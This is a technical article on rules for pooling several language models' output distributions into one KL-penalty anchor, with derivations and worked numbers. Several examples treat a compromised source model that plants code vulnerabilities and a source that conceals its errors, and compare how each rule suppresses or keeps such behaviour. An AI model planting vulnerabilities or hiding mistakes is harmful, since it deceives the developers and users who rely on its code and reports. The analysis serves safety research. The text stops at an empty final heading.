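# Rules for pooling several model distributions into one regularization anchor, and which alignment properties each preserves

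## What a pooled anchor is and what it might preserve

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict text and then fine-tune it, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many fine-tuning methods also penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference distribution, called the anchor. The anchor is usually the model from before fine-tuning. A pooled anchor instead combines the output distributions of several source models into one reference, using a formula called a pooling rule.

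The pooling formula matters because the anchor determines how strongly training penalizes each behaviour. The penalty is small for behaviours that are likely under the anchor and larger for unlikely ones, so the model needs more reward to learn those. If two source models differ in how often they plant a security hole in code or admit an error, the pooling rule determines which model's rate sets the penalty.

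### Reward minus a penalty

The model in training, seen as a distribution over responses, goes by the name of policy. Reward alone is a poor guide for it. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the policy that maximizes expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for the top. That would happen even with a reward function that captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty. Write $\pi(y)$ for the policy's probability of response $y$, $q(y)$ for the anchor's and $r(y)$ for the reward, all for one fixed prompt. Training then maximizes

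$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy and anchor are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the anchor makes unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of KL divergence.

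This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

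$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total equal one. Each response starts from its probability under the anchor, and the reward multiplies it up or down.

The constant cancels when we compare two responses $a$ and $b$, so the ratio $\pi^*(a)/\pi^*(b)$ equals $q(a)/q(b)$ times $\exp((r(a)-r(b))/\beta)$. If the anchor makes $a$ a thousand times rarer than $b$, the policy produces them equally often only when $a$'s reward is higher by $\beta\ln(1000)$, about $6.9\beta$, which is 0.69 when $\beta = 0.1$. If $a$ is a million times rarer, the required lead only doubles, to $13.8\beta$, because it grows with the logarithm of the rarity. When the reward function gives two responses the same reward, however else they differ, the exponential factor is one and the policy keeps the anchor's ratio between them exactly.

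*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that no finite reward can raise the probability of a response to which the anchor assigns exactly zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to any response, so in practice a large enough reward can still raise the probability of a response that the anchor makes very unlikely.

All this describes the optimum of the objective, which a real training run may not reach. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), developers use the penalty to keep a model's language from drifting, to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward, and to limit forgetting. Training code can't compute the divergence over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from samples, and the paper shows that several common ways of doing this produce biased gradients. One of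 them puts the simplest estimator directly in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty doesn't systematically pull the model toward the anchor. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, in which case a pooled anchor can't preserve anything, whichever pooling rule produced it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance without the penalty.

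### Why several sources, and in which direction to penalize

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian et al., 2025) gives the usual engineering reasons for using more than one reference model. A single reference limits what the trained model can draw on, passes on its own quirks, and leaves the many other available models unused.

A further reason has since come from practice. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how frontier developers increasingly train separate specialists from one checkpoint and then consolidate them into a single model. They usually do this by distillation, in which the student model writes responses and a teacher's distribution corrects them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for one student, and the training objective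 in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the student to each of them. Taken literally, that sum amounts to a single penalty toward a geometric pool of the teachers.

Most such pipelines, however, route each query to one teacher instead of pooling, so a mathematics problem goes to the mathematics specialist. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, tried a variant that uses every teacher for every token. If all the teachers would raise a token's probability, or all would lower it, the student follows them. If they conflict, the student follows the specialist for that domain, unless the specialist conflicts strongly with the others, in which case the token gets zero reward. The variant beat routing on mathematics and code.

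Pooling distributions also differs from averaging the models' weights, which produces a new network whose outputs may not resemble any average of the original models' outputs. Liang and colleagues found that uniform weight averaging recovered 24.1% of six specialists' average gain over the starting model, while their full distillation recipe recovered 97.0%. That recipe starts from the averaged weights and keeps a frozen copy of them as an extra teacher, which works much like an anchor.

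The reason for pooling closest to alignment is that a developer may have several models and believe that most are safe, but not know which ones. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) works from the principle that a response supported by more models carries less risk. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) aims for an output about as safe as the average of the safest few models in the group, with no output at all when the models overlap too little. Guarding against a bad model in this way is nearly the opposite of pooling models for their special talents.

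Whatever the motive, the developer has two decisions to make: how to build the anchor, and how to measure distance from it. The penalty above runs from policy to anchor and goes by the name of reverse KL. Forward KL, from anchor to policy, swaps the two distributions. It leads to a different optimum, which Aminian and colleagues also state:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,q(y)}{C - r(y)},$$

with $C$ a constant above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The exponential has gone. A response a thousand times rarer than its rival now draws level by bringing its reward a thousand times closer to $C$ than the rival's. The infinite penalties differ as well. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy does something the anchor rules out, and forward KL becomes infinite if the policy entirely abandons something the anchor allows.

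GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in fine-tuning with a reward, the optimal policy depends jointly on the reward, the anchor, and the direction and strength of the KL penalty. The intuition that reverse KL gives narrow policies and forward KL broad ones therefore transfers badly to this setting. Any pooling rule can be used with either direction. Reverse KL is the usual choice, and the penalties below refer to it.

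### The pooling rules

Suppose $K$ sources have distributions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that sum to one. Each rule combines the sources' probabilities for a response into one number. Except with the linear pool, these numbers may not sum to one over all responses, so a second step divides them by their total.

Take two equally weighted sources that disagree about a response. The first gives it probability 0.5 and the second 0.005. To see the effect of rescaling, suppose there is only one alternative response, with probability 0.5 under the first source and 0.995 under the second. The last column of the table shows how much higher the disputed response's reward divided by $\beta$ must be than the alternative's for the policy to produce both equally often.

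| Pool | Formula before rescaling | Before rescaling | After rescaling | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$ | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 1.1 |
| Geometric | $\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$ | 0.05 | 0.066 | 2.6 |
| Harmonic | $\left(\sum_i w_i/p_i(y)\right)^{-1}$ | 0.0099 | 0.015 | 4.2 |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i(y)$ | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |
| Multiplicative | $\prod_i p_i(y)$ | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 5.3 |
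| Median | middle value of the $p_i(y)$ | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 1.1 |

The same two distributions produce anchors that differ fiftyfold on this response. The linear pool stays near half the larger probability however small the other becomes. The geometric pool averages the logarithms, so its value of 0.05 is a tenth of one source's probability and ten times the other's. The harmonic mean is close to the smaller probability and never exceeds twice that value when two sources have equal weight.

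Rescaling makes the cautious rules somewhat less cautious, by an amount that depends on the probabilities the sources give to the other possibilities. For the minimum pool, the total before rescaling is 0.505, which is the overlap of the two sources, or the probability they share. If the overlap were tiny, dividing by it would greatly inflate the small probabilities that remained. A developer can choose abstention in that case, which means returning no output. The geometric pool has a similar weakness. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of the theory for panels of human experts, defines it only for sources that give every possibility a positive probability. Otherwise every possibility might get a zero from at least one source, leaving nothing to rescale.

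With two sources, the median is by convention their midpoint, which makes it an equal-weight linear pool. The two methods can differ only with three or more sources. If a third source gave the response a probability of 0.004, the median would fall to 0.005 before rescaling, and it would stay there even if the highest source rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

The exponents in the multiplicative pool do not sum to one, so the pool can be more extreme than any of its sources. Dietrich and List defend it for experts with private evidence. Suppose the members of a climate panel start from a much lower common estimate of some event's probability, and each reaches 0.9 using evidence that nobody else has. The group as a whole then knows more than any member and should go above 0.9. If they all looked at the same evidence, 0.9 is the right answer, and multiplying would count that evidence several times. Dietrich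 and List also allow the product to include a fixed distribution that represents shared background knowledge. The table uses a uniform one, which drops out. Language models trained on much the same text look more like the panel with shared evidence, though models shaped by different specialists' data would fall somewhere between the two cases.

Four of these rules lie on one scale. The generalized mean with power $\tau$ is

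$$\left(\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

A power of 1 gives the linear pool, and a power of $-1$ gives the harmonic pool. The limit is the geometric pool as the power approaches 0, the minimum as it goes to minus infinity, and the maximum as it goes to plus infinity. Lowering the power never raises a response's value before rescaling, so the values in the table's first four rows fall in order. The median and the multiplicative pool aren't part of this family, but the multiplicative pool is the equal-weight geometric pool raised to the power $K$ and rescaled, which makes it sharper.

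Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that every member of the family with a finite power is the distribution that minimizes a weighted sum of divergences to the sources. The divergences come from a standard family with a parameter $\alpha = 1-\tau$:

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \sum_y q(y)^{\alpha}\,p(y)^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

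Its two limiting cases are the two directions of KL. The geometric pool minimizes the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$, and the linear pool the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)$. The minimum and the maximum are limits of the family and minimize the largest divergence to any source in place of a sum. So each rule is the best compromise under some definition of distance, and no appeal to "the closest distribution to all the sources" can settle which to use. (Chan and colleagues call the geometric pool the product. It is not the multiplicative pool.)

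With a power of zero or below, the pool gives an output zero probability if any source does, while with a power above zero, it does so only if every source does. Chan and colleagues describe the two regimes as seeking consensus and seeking coverage.

Work on multiple reference models has used both the geometric and the harmonic pool as anchors, and the two are easy to confuse. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains that earlier work by Le and colleagues got the harmonic anchor by optimizing a convenient lower bound on the objective, while the geometric anchor comes from optimizing the objective itself.

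### What a pool might leave unchanged

Theorists of opinion pooling state requirements and then work out which rules meet them. Dietrich and List recommend this approach because a requirement such as "respect unanimous opinions" is easier to judge than a formula. Their requirements apply to language models if an "event" is taken to be a set of responses, such as all responses in French or all responses whose code contains a certain flaw.

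**Whole-distribution unanimity** requires that if all sources have the same distribution, the pool has it too. This requirement is weak, since two separately trained models will never assign the same probability to every response.

**Event unanimity** is more demanding. It requires that whenever all sources give a set of responses the same total probability, the pool gives the set that probability too. Suppose a model has made an error and could admit it in either of two wordings. One source gives the wordings probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Both sources admit the error half the time, so the pool must too. Whole-distribution unanimity doesn't constrain the pool here, because the two distributions differ.

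**Event-wise independence** requires that the pool's probability for a set of responses depend only on the sources' probabilities for that set. If the sources begin to disagree about tone in their sound code but write flawed code as often as before, the anchor's rate of flawed code should not change. Rescaling can violate this requirement because the total by which a rule divides includes every response. Dietrich and List mention the practical advantage that nobody can shift the pooled probability of one event by adding others to the list under consideration.

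**Independence preservation** requires that if two things are statistically independent in every source, they remain independent in the pool. For example, if in every source the chance of flawed code is the same whether the comments are in English or in French, the pool should not create a link between the two. For alignment, the worry is that the pool's bad behaviour could cluster around some feature even though no source had such a pattern. Dietrich and List doubt that every independence should be preserved, since some are accidental, and they would protect only those that reflect how things are causally connected.

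**External Bayesianity** means that pooling the sources and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating every source on that evidence and then pooling. Bayesian updating multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. The optimal policy under reverse KL has the same form, with $q(y)$ as the prior and $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ as the likelihood, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the right way to understand such fine-tuning. External Bayesianity therefore determines whether a developer can pool the models before or after fine-tuning and get the same result.

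### Rarity and presence

These requirements apply whether a behaviour is good or bad, but alignment properties depend on that distinction. There are two kinds of alignment property, and they place opposing demands on a pooling rule. Properties of rarity require behaviours such as planting a vulnerability in code to be very uncommon, while properties of presence require behaviours such as admitting a mistake to be common when the situation calls for them.

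Which pool in the table is better depends on what the disputed response does. Suppose it plants a vulnerability. Then the source that gives it probability 0.5 is a compromised model, and a good anchor should stay close to the other source. The minimum pool lowers the response's probability to about 1%, so the reward function would have to favour it by $4.6\beta$ before the policy produced it half the time. The linear pool leaves it at 25%, and an advantage of only $1.1\beta$ would be enough. Now suppose the response admits an error. The source that gives it 0.5 is then the honest one, and the minimum pool nearly eliminates that source's contribution. If the reward function gives a candid answer and a plausible cover-up the same reward, the policy keeps the anchor's 1% probability of admitting the error.

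If pooling loses a behaviour, fine-tuning can restore it only by incurring the penalty for moving away from the anchor. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyse a method whose target is a frozen reference reweighted by an exponential of the reward. They observe that such a target can only preserve or reweight the modes (distinct clusters of behaviour) already in the reference. A presence property therefore depends on the pool having kept the behaviour at some reasonable level before fine-tuning.

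The two kinds are distinct, even though admitting a mistake is common exactly when concealing it is rare, because the pooling rules do not treat a behaviour and its absence alike. The cautious rules give the most influence to the source that assigns a response the lowest probability. A source that almost never admits mistakes gives admission a probability of 0.005, which nearly vetoes it, while the honest source gives concealment 0.5, which is far too high to veto it. The minimum pool therefore conceals 99% of the time, almost as often as the worse source. If the honest source gave concealment 0.005, the pool would split evenly between admitting and concealing, and it would favour admission only if that probability were lower still.

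Whether a behaviour should be common or rare also depends on the prompt. The anchor is a separate distribution for each prompt, and refusals should be common after a request for nerve-agent synthesis but rare after a request for a soup recipe. A source that refuses too readily and one that refuses too seldom can be wrong on different prompts, but a fixed rule with fixed weights combines them in the same way on every prompt.

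## The case for linear pooling: every source keeps its share

To draw a response from a linear pool, one can pick a single source at random, with probability equal to its weight, and sample the whole response from it. (Generating from the same pool token by token would require weights that change during the response.) A source with a weight of one third therefore produces a third of the responses on average, regardless of the other sources. Under the geometric pool and the cautious rules, if one source gives a response low probability, that response can nearly disappear, even if another source would often produce it.

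Defenders of linear pooling think a pool should treat its sources in this proportional way. Their main support is a theorem showing that linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies two modest-looking requirements.

### Why only weighted averages qualify

If there are at least three possible outcomes and a pooling rule must work for any distributions the sources might have, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both event-wise independence and whole-distribution unanimity. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981).

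This is surprising because event-wise independence seems to allow almost any formula, even a different one for each set of responses. The proof rules out the other formulas in stages.

Given event-wise independence, the weak unanimity requirement (whole-distribution unanimity) implies the strong one (event unanimity). Suppose every source gives a set of responses probability 0.2, but the sources' distributions otherwise differ. By event-wise independence, the pool must give the set the same probability as it would if the sources all shared one distribution that gave the set 0.2. Whole-distribution unanimity requires the pool to match that shared distribution, so the pool must give the set probability 0.2.

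Next, the formula must be the same for every set. We can divide the responses into sets A, B and C. In one scenario, the sources give A various probabilities, B zero, and C the remainder. In another, the probabilities for A and B are swapped. Each source's probability for C is the same in both scenarios, so the pooled probability for C must be too. That leaves the same probability for A in the first scenario as for B in the second. The formula therefore treats A and B alike, and similar comparisons cover the other sets.

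In separate papers, McConway (1981) and Wagner (1982) showed that a single formula for all sets has to be linear, according to Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. Write $f(x_1,\dots,x_K)$ for the pool's probability for a set to which the sources give $x_1,\dots,x_K$. If source $i$ gives A probability $a_i$ and B probability $b_i$, the pool's probability for "A or B" must equal the sum of its probabilities for each:

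$$f(a_1+b_1,\dots,a_K+b_K) = f(a_1,\dots,a_K) + f(b_1,\dots,b_K).$$

Applying this to one source at a time splits $f$ into one contribution per source. Doubling or halving a source's probability does the same to its contribution. Since contributions are never negative, each must be a constant times the source's probability (this step is known as Cauchy's functional equation). These constants are the weights, and they sum to one because the pool gives a set probability one whenever every source does.

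The argument fails when there are only two outcomes. The probability of one then fixes the probability of the other, so even the geometric pool satisfies event-wise independence. This exception doesn't apply to language models, which have far more than two possible responses. The argument also needs the unanimity requirement, because without it a rule could mix a fixed distribution of the developer's choosing into the average.

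The weights must be the same for every set of responses. A developer might prefer to trust one source about secure code and another about flawed code. Suppose the first source assigns probability 0.9 to secure code and 0.1 to flawed code, while the second assigns 0.7 and 0.3. Using the first source's number for secure code and the second's for flawed code gives 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Dietrich and List concede that varying the weights in this way would be attractive, since few experts are equally good on every question. With language models, a developer can partly avoid the problem because the theorem applies to one prompt at a time, so a mathematics specialist can have more weight on mathematics problems.

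### What averaging guarantees

For any fixed set $S$ of responses, the linear pool $q$ satisfies

$$q(S) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(S).$$

One benefit is that evaluations of the sources carry over to the pool. If testers find that three equally weighted models write insecure code in 2%, 4% and 9% of their responses to some prompt, they can calculate the pool's rate, 5%, without building the pool. By the theorem, no other rule that respects unanimity allows this for every behaviour. To calculate the pool's rate under another rule, testers generally also need the sources' probabilities for other responses.

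The identity also implies that the anchor's rate of any behaviour lies between the lowest and highest rates among its sources. How reassuring this is depends on the sources. If two of three models insert a vulnerability in 0.1% of responses and the third does so in 30%, the equal-weight pool does so in about 10%, which is about a hundred times the rate of the two safer models.

As with rates, if a developer scores every response for harm, a linear pool's mean score is the weighted mean of its sources' mean scores. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) prove a converse in *Opinion Pooling*, building on work by Philippe Mongin. If a pooled distribution is not a weighted average of its sources, then some way of scoring responses gives every source a mean below a threshold and the pool a mean above it. If that score happens to measure harm, the pool is more harmful on average than every source.

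This is probably the best argument for linear pooling as a safety measure, but it proves only that some such score exists, and the developer may not care about that score. The argument also counts against linear pooling, because if the sign of the score is reversed, the same pool does better than every source, which a linear pool can never do.

People disagree about whether a pooled probability should be able to fall outside the range of its sources' probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. An equal-weight linear pool gives 96.5%, so the colleague's support makes the first doctor less sure. Christensen thinks it should make the doctor more sure. Similarly, if several independently built models all avoid an action, a developer might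 treat their agreement as stronger evidence against it than any one model's rate. A linear pool can't reflect that inference, because it never gives the action a lower probability than every source does.

If the developer would otherwise pick one source at random, linear pooling lowers the expected squared error whenever the sources disagree. Suppose the right refusal rate for a borderline prompt is 10%, and three models refuse at rates of 2%, 6% and 31%. Their squared errors average about 174, in squared percentage points. The equal-weight pool refuses 13% of the time, for a squared error of 9. This gain is general, because the squared error of the average always equals the average squared error minus the variance among the sources. Elkin and Pettigrew prove that no other formula can guarantee an error no higher than the sources' average, whatever the right answer is. But the guarantee only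 compares pooling with a random choice, so a developer who knew which model was best could do better by using that one alone.

### Forward KL with several references

Linear pooling also arises from a natural training objective, in which the developer penalizes the policy $\pi$ for its forward KL divergence from each source separately. Each penalty has the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p_i(y)\log p_i(y) - \sum_y p_i(y)\log \pi(y).$$

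Only the second sum involves the policy. Weighting the penalties and adding them turns the second sums into $-\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)$, where $q$ is the linear pool. The policy's penalty therefore depends on the sources only through their average, and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ is zero only when $\pi = q$. So the linear pool minimizes the weighted sum, and penalizing divergence from each source by its weight amounts to penalizing divergence from the pool. The penalty is also easy to implement. Apart from a constant, $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\pi)$ is the ordinary training loss on text sampled from source $i$, so a developer can apply the penalty by training partly on responses from the sources, mixed in proportion to the weights.

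*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* includes the exact solution when the objective is reward minus $\beta$ times this weighted sum. Aminian and colleagues obtain the single-reference formula with the linear pool in place of the reference:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)}{C - r(y)}.$$

They describe the solution as implicit, because it gives no direct formula for the constant $C$. The total probability falls steadily as $C$ rises, so a simple numerical search can find the right value.

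The denominator is always positive and finite, so the policy gives a response positive probability exactly when at least one source with positive weight does. Its support is therefore the union of those sources' supports. Penalizing reverse KL to each source instead restricts the support to their intersection, the responses to which every source gives positive probability.

Language models rarely assign exact zeros, so how much probability survives matters more than whether any does. $C$ can't exceed the highest reward by more than $\beta$, because otherwise every response would fall below its anchor probability and the total would be less than one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, every behaviour therefore keeps at least one eleventh of its rate in the pool, however low its reward.

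Suppose one of three equally weighted sources shows some behaviour 30% of the time and the others never do, so the pool's rate is 10%. The reward is 0 for this behaviour and 1 for everything else. With the pool as anchor, the forward-KL policy still shows the behaviour about 0.9% of the time, while the reverse-KL policy shows it about five times in a million. The forward penalty preserves some of the behaviour whether it is a planted vulnerability or an honest admission that gets too little reward because the reward function is faulty.

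Forward KL may also need more data. Aminian and colleagues bound how far the policy falls short of the best value of the penalized objective when developers learn the reward function from $n$ human comparisons. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under reverse KL but only $1/\sqrt{n}$ under forward KL, so 100 times as much data makes it 100 times smaller under reverse KL and 10 times smaller under forward KL. Both results assume bounded rewards, and because they are only upper bounds, they don't establish that forward KL needs more data.

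### The price of imitating one source

Most developers use reverse KL, and with that penalty a linear anchor still leaves every source within easy reach. The pool's probability for a response is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w_i\,p_i(y)$. So $q(y) \ge w_i\,p_i(y)$ for every response, and

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)} \le \log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_i(y)} + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Averaging over the policy's responses gives

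$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

If the policy copies source $i$ exactly, the first term on the right is zero. With three equally weighted sources, the policy's KL divergence from the anchor is then at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At $\beta = 0.1$, a gain of 0.11 in average reward offsets the resulting penalty.

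The limit applies to the whole response, however long it is. With a single reference that differed from the imitated model by 0.05 nats per token, the penalty on a thousand-token response would be 50 nats. Under the linear pool, the policy incurs the penalty for departing from the mixture only once, and the total stays below 1.1 nats.

Linear pooling is very attractive for properties of presence because it preserves every source's good habits, though it makes them less frequent. If one model admits its errors 90% of the time and two others never do, pooling them with equal weights gives a rate of 30%. A reward function that scores admission and concealment equally leaves the rate there, while a reward advantage of about $3\beta$ for admission raises it back to 90%.

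The same bound applies to a compromised source, and it depends only on that source's weight, however strongly the other models avoid what the compromised one does. Cutting the weight from a third to a hundredth raises the limit only from 1.1 nats to 4.6, and a developer who doesn't know which source is compromised can't single it out for a lower weight. The small penalty for imitating a source is the basis of Cohen and colleagues' objection to mixture anchors, which belongs with the case for passing only what the sources share.

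### Is event-wise independence worth having?

The theorem's persuasiveness depends on event-wise independence, the one premise in doubt. Dietrich and List trace the premise's appeal to an idea they associate with Condorcet, that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. The premise also lets a committee settle one question at a time, and McConway proved it equivalent to requiring that the group's answer to a question stay the same when other questions are added or removed.

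But a probability distribution covers far more than the issues anyone cares about. If the members' views on blizzards and on interest rates are available, the collective probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" need not depend only on their probabilities for that combination. For a language model, a similar example might be the set of responses that either contain a security flaw or are in French. A developer has good reason to want the pool's rate of security flaws to depend only on the sources' rates, but little reason to want the same for this combination.

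Linear pooling can still follow when the independence requirement is restricted to meaningful behaviours. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) keep the full distribution but require independence only for "basic" events, from which the others derive. Under various further assumptions, the pool must still be linear on the basic events, or at least use one formula for all of them. A developer could thus average the sources' rates of flawed code and of French while leaving open how often the two occur together. That freedom could be useful because ordinary linear pooling can create correlations that no source has.

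Dietrich and List raise a more basic doubt about what linear pooling is for. They accept it as a fair procedure for representing several opinions but not as a way to combine the information behind them. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a result that illustrates the difference. It concerns a person with no view of their own who would adopt either of two experts' probabilities on hearing that expert alone, but would take a fixed weighted average on hearing both. No coherent set of prior beliefs permits this unless the person is certain that the experts will agree. To be willing to average, the person must expect that, whatever probability either expert gives, the other's will equal it on average, and this can hold for both experts only if their probabilities never differ.

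The result counts against linear pooling if we treat the sources' probabilities as evidence about how a good model would behave, but not if the anchor is only meant to represent the sources in fixed proportions. It also gives no reason to prefer a particular replacement, since Snow Zhang has shown that a large range of other pooling rules fail the same test.

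## The case for geometric pooling: averaging log-probabilities

Suppose a developer has several reference models and penalizes the policy for its reverse KL divergence from each one, with source $i$ carrying the share $w_i$ of the total. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i).$$

This objective has the same optimum as a single penalty toward the geometric pool, even though no pool appears in it. So anyone who sums reverse KL penalties this way, as DeepSeek does when distilling its specialists, is already using a geometric anchor.

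### One penalty in place of several

The proof in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* is short. Write every divergence as an average over the policy's responses. The weights sum to one, so the $\log\pi(y)$ terms merge into a single term:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\log\pi(y) - \sum_i w_i\log p_i(y)\Big].$$

The weighted sum of logarithms on the right is the logarithm of $\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$, which is the geometric pool before rescaling. Let $F$ be the total of that product over all responses, and $q$ the rescaled pool. The product then equals $F\,q(y)$, and substituting it gives

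$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{F\,q(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) - \log F.$$

$F$ depends on the prompt and the sources but not on the policy, so $\log F$ has no effect on which policy is best. By Hölder's inequality, $F$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the sources are identical. The summed penalty is therefore at least $-\log F$. For the two sources in the first section's table, $F$ is 0.755, so the sum can't fall below 0.28 nats even if the policy matches the pool.

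With the several penalties reduced to one, the single-reference formula gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

For any two responses $a$ and $b$, this means

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \sum_i w_i\log\frac{p_i(a)}{p_i(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

To become as likely as a common response, a rare one thus needs a reward lead equal to the weighted average of the leads it would need with each source alone as the anchor. In the same table, the disputed response needs no lead under the first source and $5.3\beta$ under the second, so it needs about $2.6\beta$ under the pool.

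The identity also gives the penalty for imitating one source. If the policy copies source $i$, its divergence from the pool is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j) + \log F.$$

Under a linear pool this divergence never exceeds $\ln(1/w_i)$, however long the response, but a geometric pool has no such cap. If three equally weighted sources each differ from the other two by 0.05 nats per token, copying one of them for a thousand tokens incurs a penalty of roughly 17 nats, compared with at most 1.1 under the linear pool. The 17-nat estimate treats the tokens as independent and the differences as small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward would have to rise by 1.7 to offset the geometric pool's penalty, instead of at most 0.11. This is an advantage for a developer who suspects that one source is compromised but doesn't know which, but the pool penalizes imitation of a source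 with unusually good habits just as heavily.

The policy's support is the intersection of the sources' supports because zero raised to a positive power is zero, so if any source gives an output zero probability, the whole product is zero.

Adding references doesn't let the policy earn more reward for a given penalty. Aminian and colleagues show that the best value of the summed objective is at most the weighted average of the best values with each source alone. This is because the summed objective uses one policy for all the sources, while the separate problems can each use a different one.

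### How much data the reward function needs

The $1/n$ rate given earlier for reverse KL, where $n$ is the number of human comparisons, applies to the policy's shortfall on the penalized objective. For the shortfall in reward alone, Aminian and colleagues obtain only a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

These results rest on several assumptions. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R$, and the developer selects the reward function from a finite set of $M$ candidates. There is also a coverage condition: no policy within a certain KL distance of the pool may make any response more than $C$ times as likely as the pool does. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall on the penalized objective is then at most

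$$\frac{128\,C\,e^{4R}R^2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound's constants are so large that, with $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, a thousand candidate reward functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, its most favourable value, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 takes about seven million comparisons. The bound is useful for understanding the rate of improvement, but not for deciding how much data to collect. It also assumes that the compared responses come from the geometric pool itself, and sampling whole responses exactly from that pool is difficult because $F$ is a sum over every possible response.

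The $1/n$ rate does not favour geometric pooling over other rules either. For a single reference, earlier analyses required data in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ to bring the shortfall down to $\epsilon$, the same as with no penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) improved this to $1/\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$ in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The later proof for several references treats the pool as one fixed reference, so a linear pool under reverse KL would get the same rate, with its own value of $C$.

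### The initial and current models as two sources

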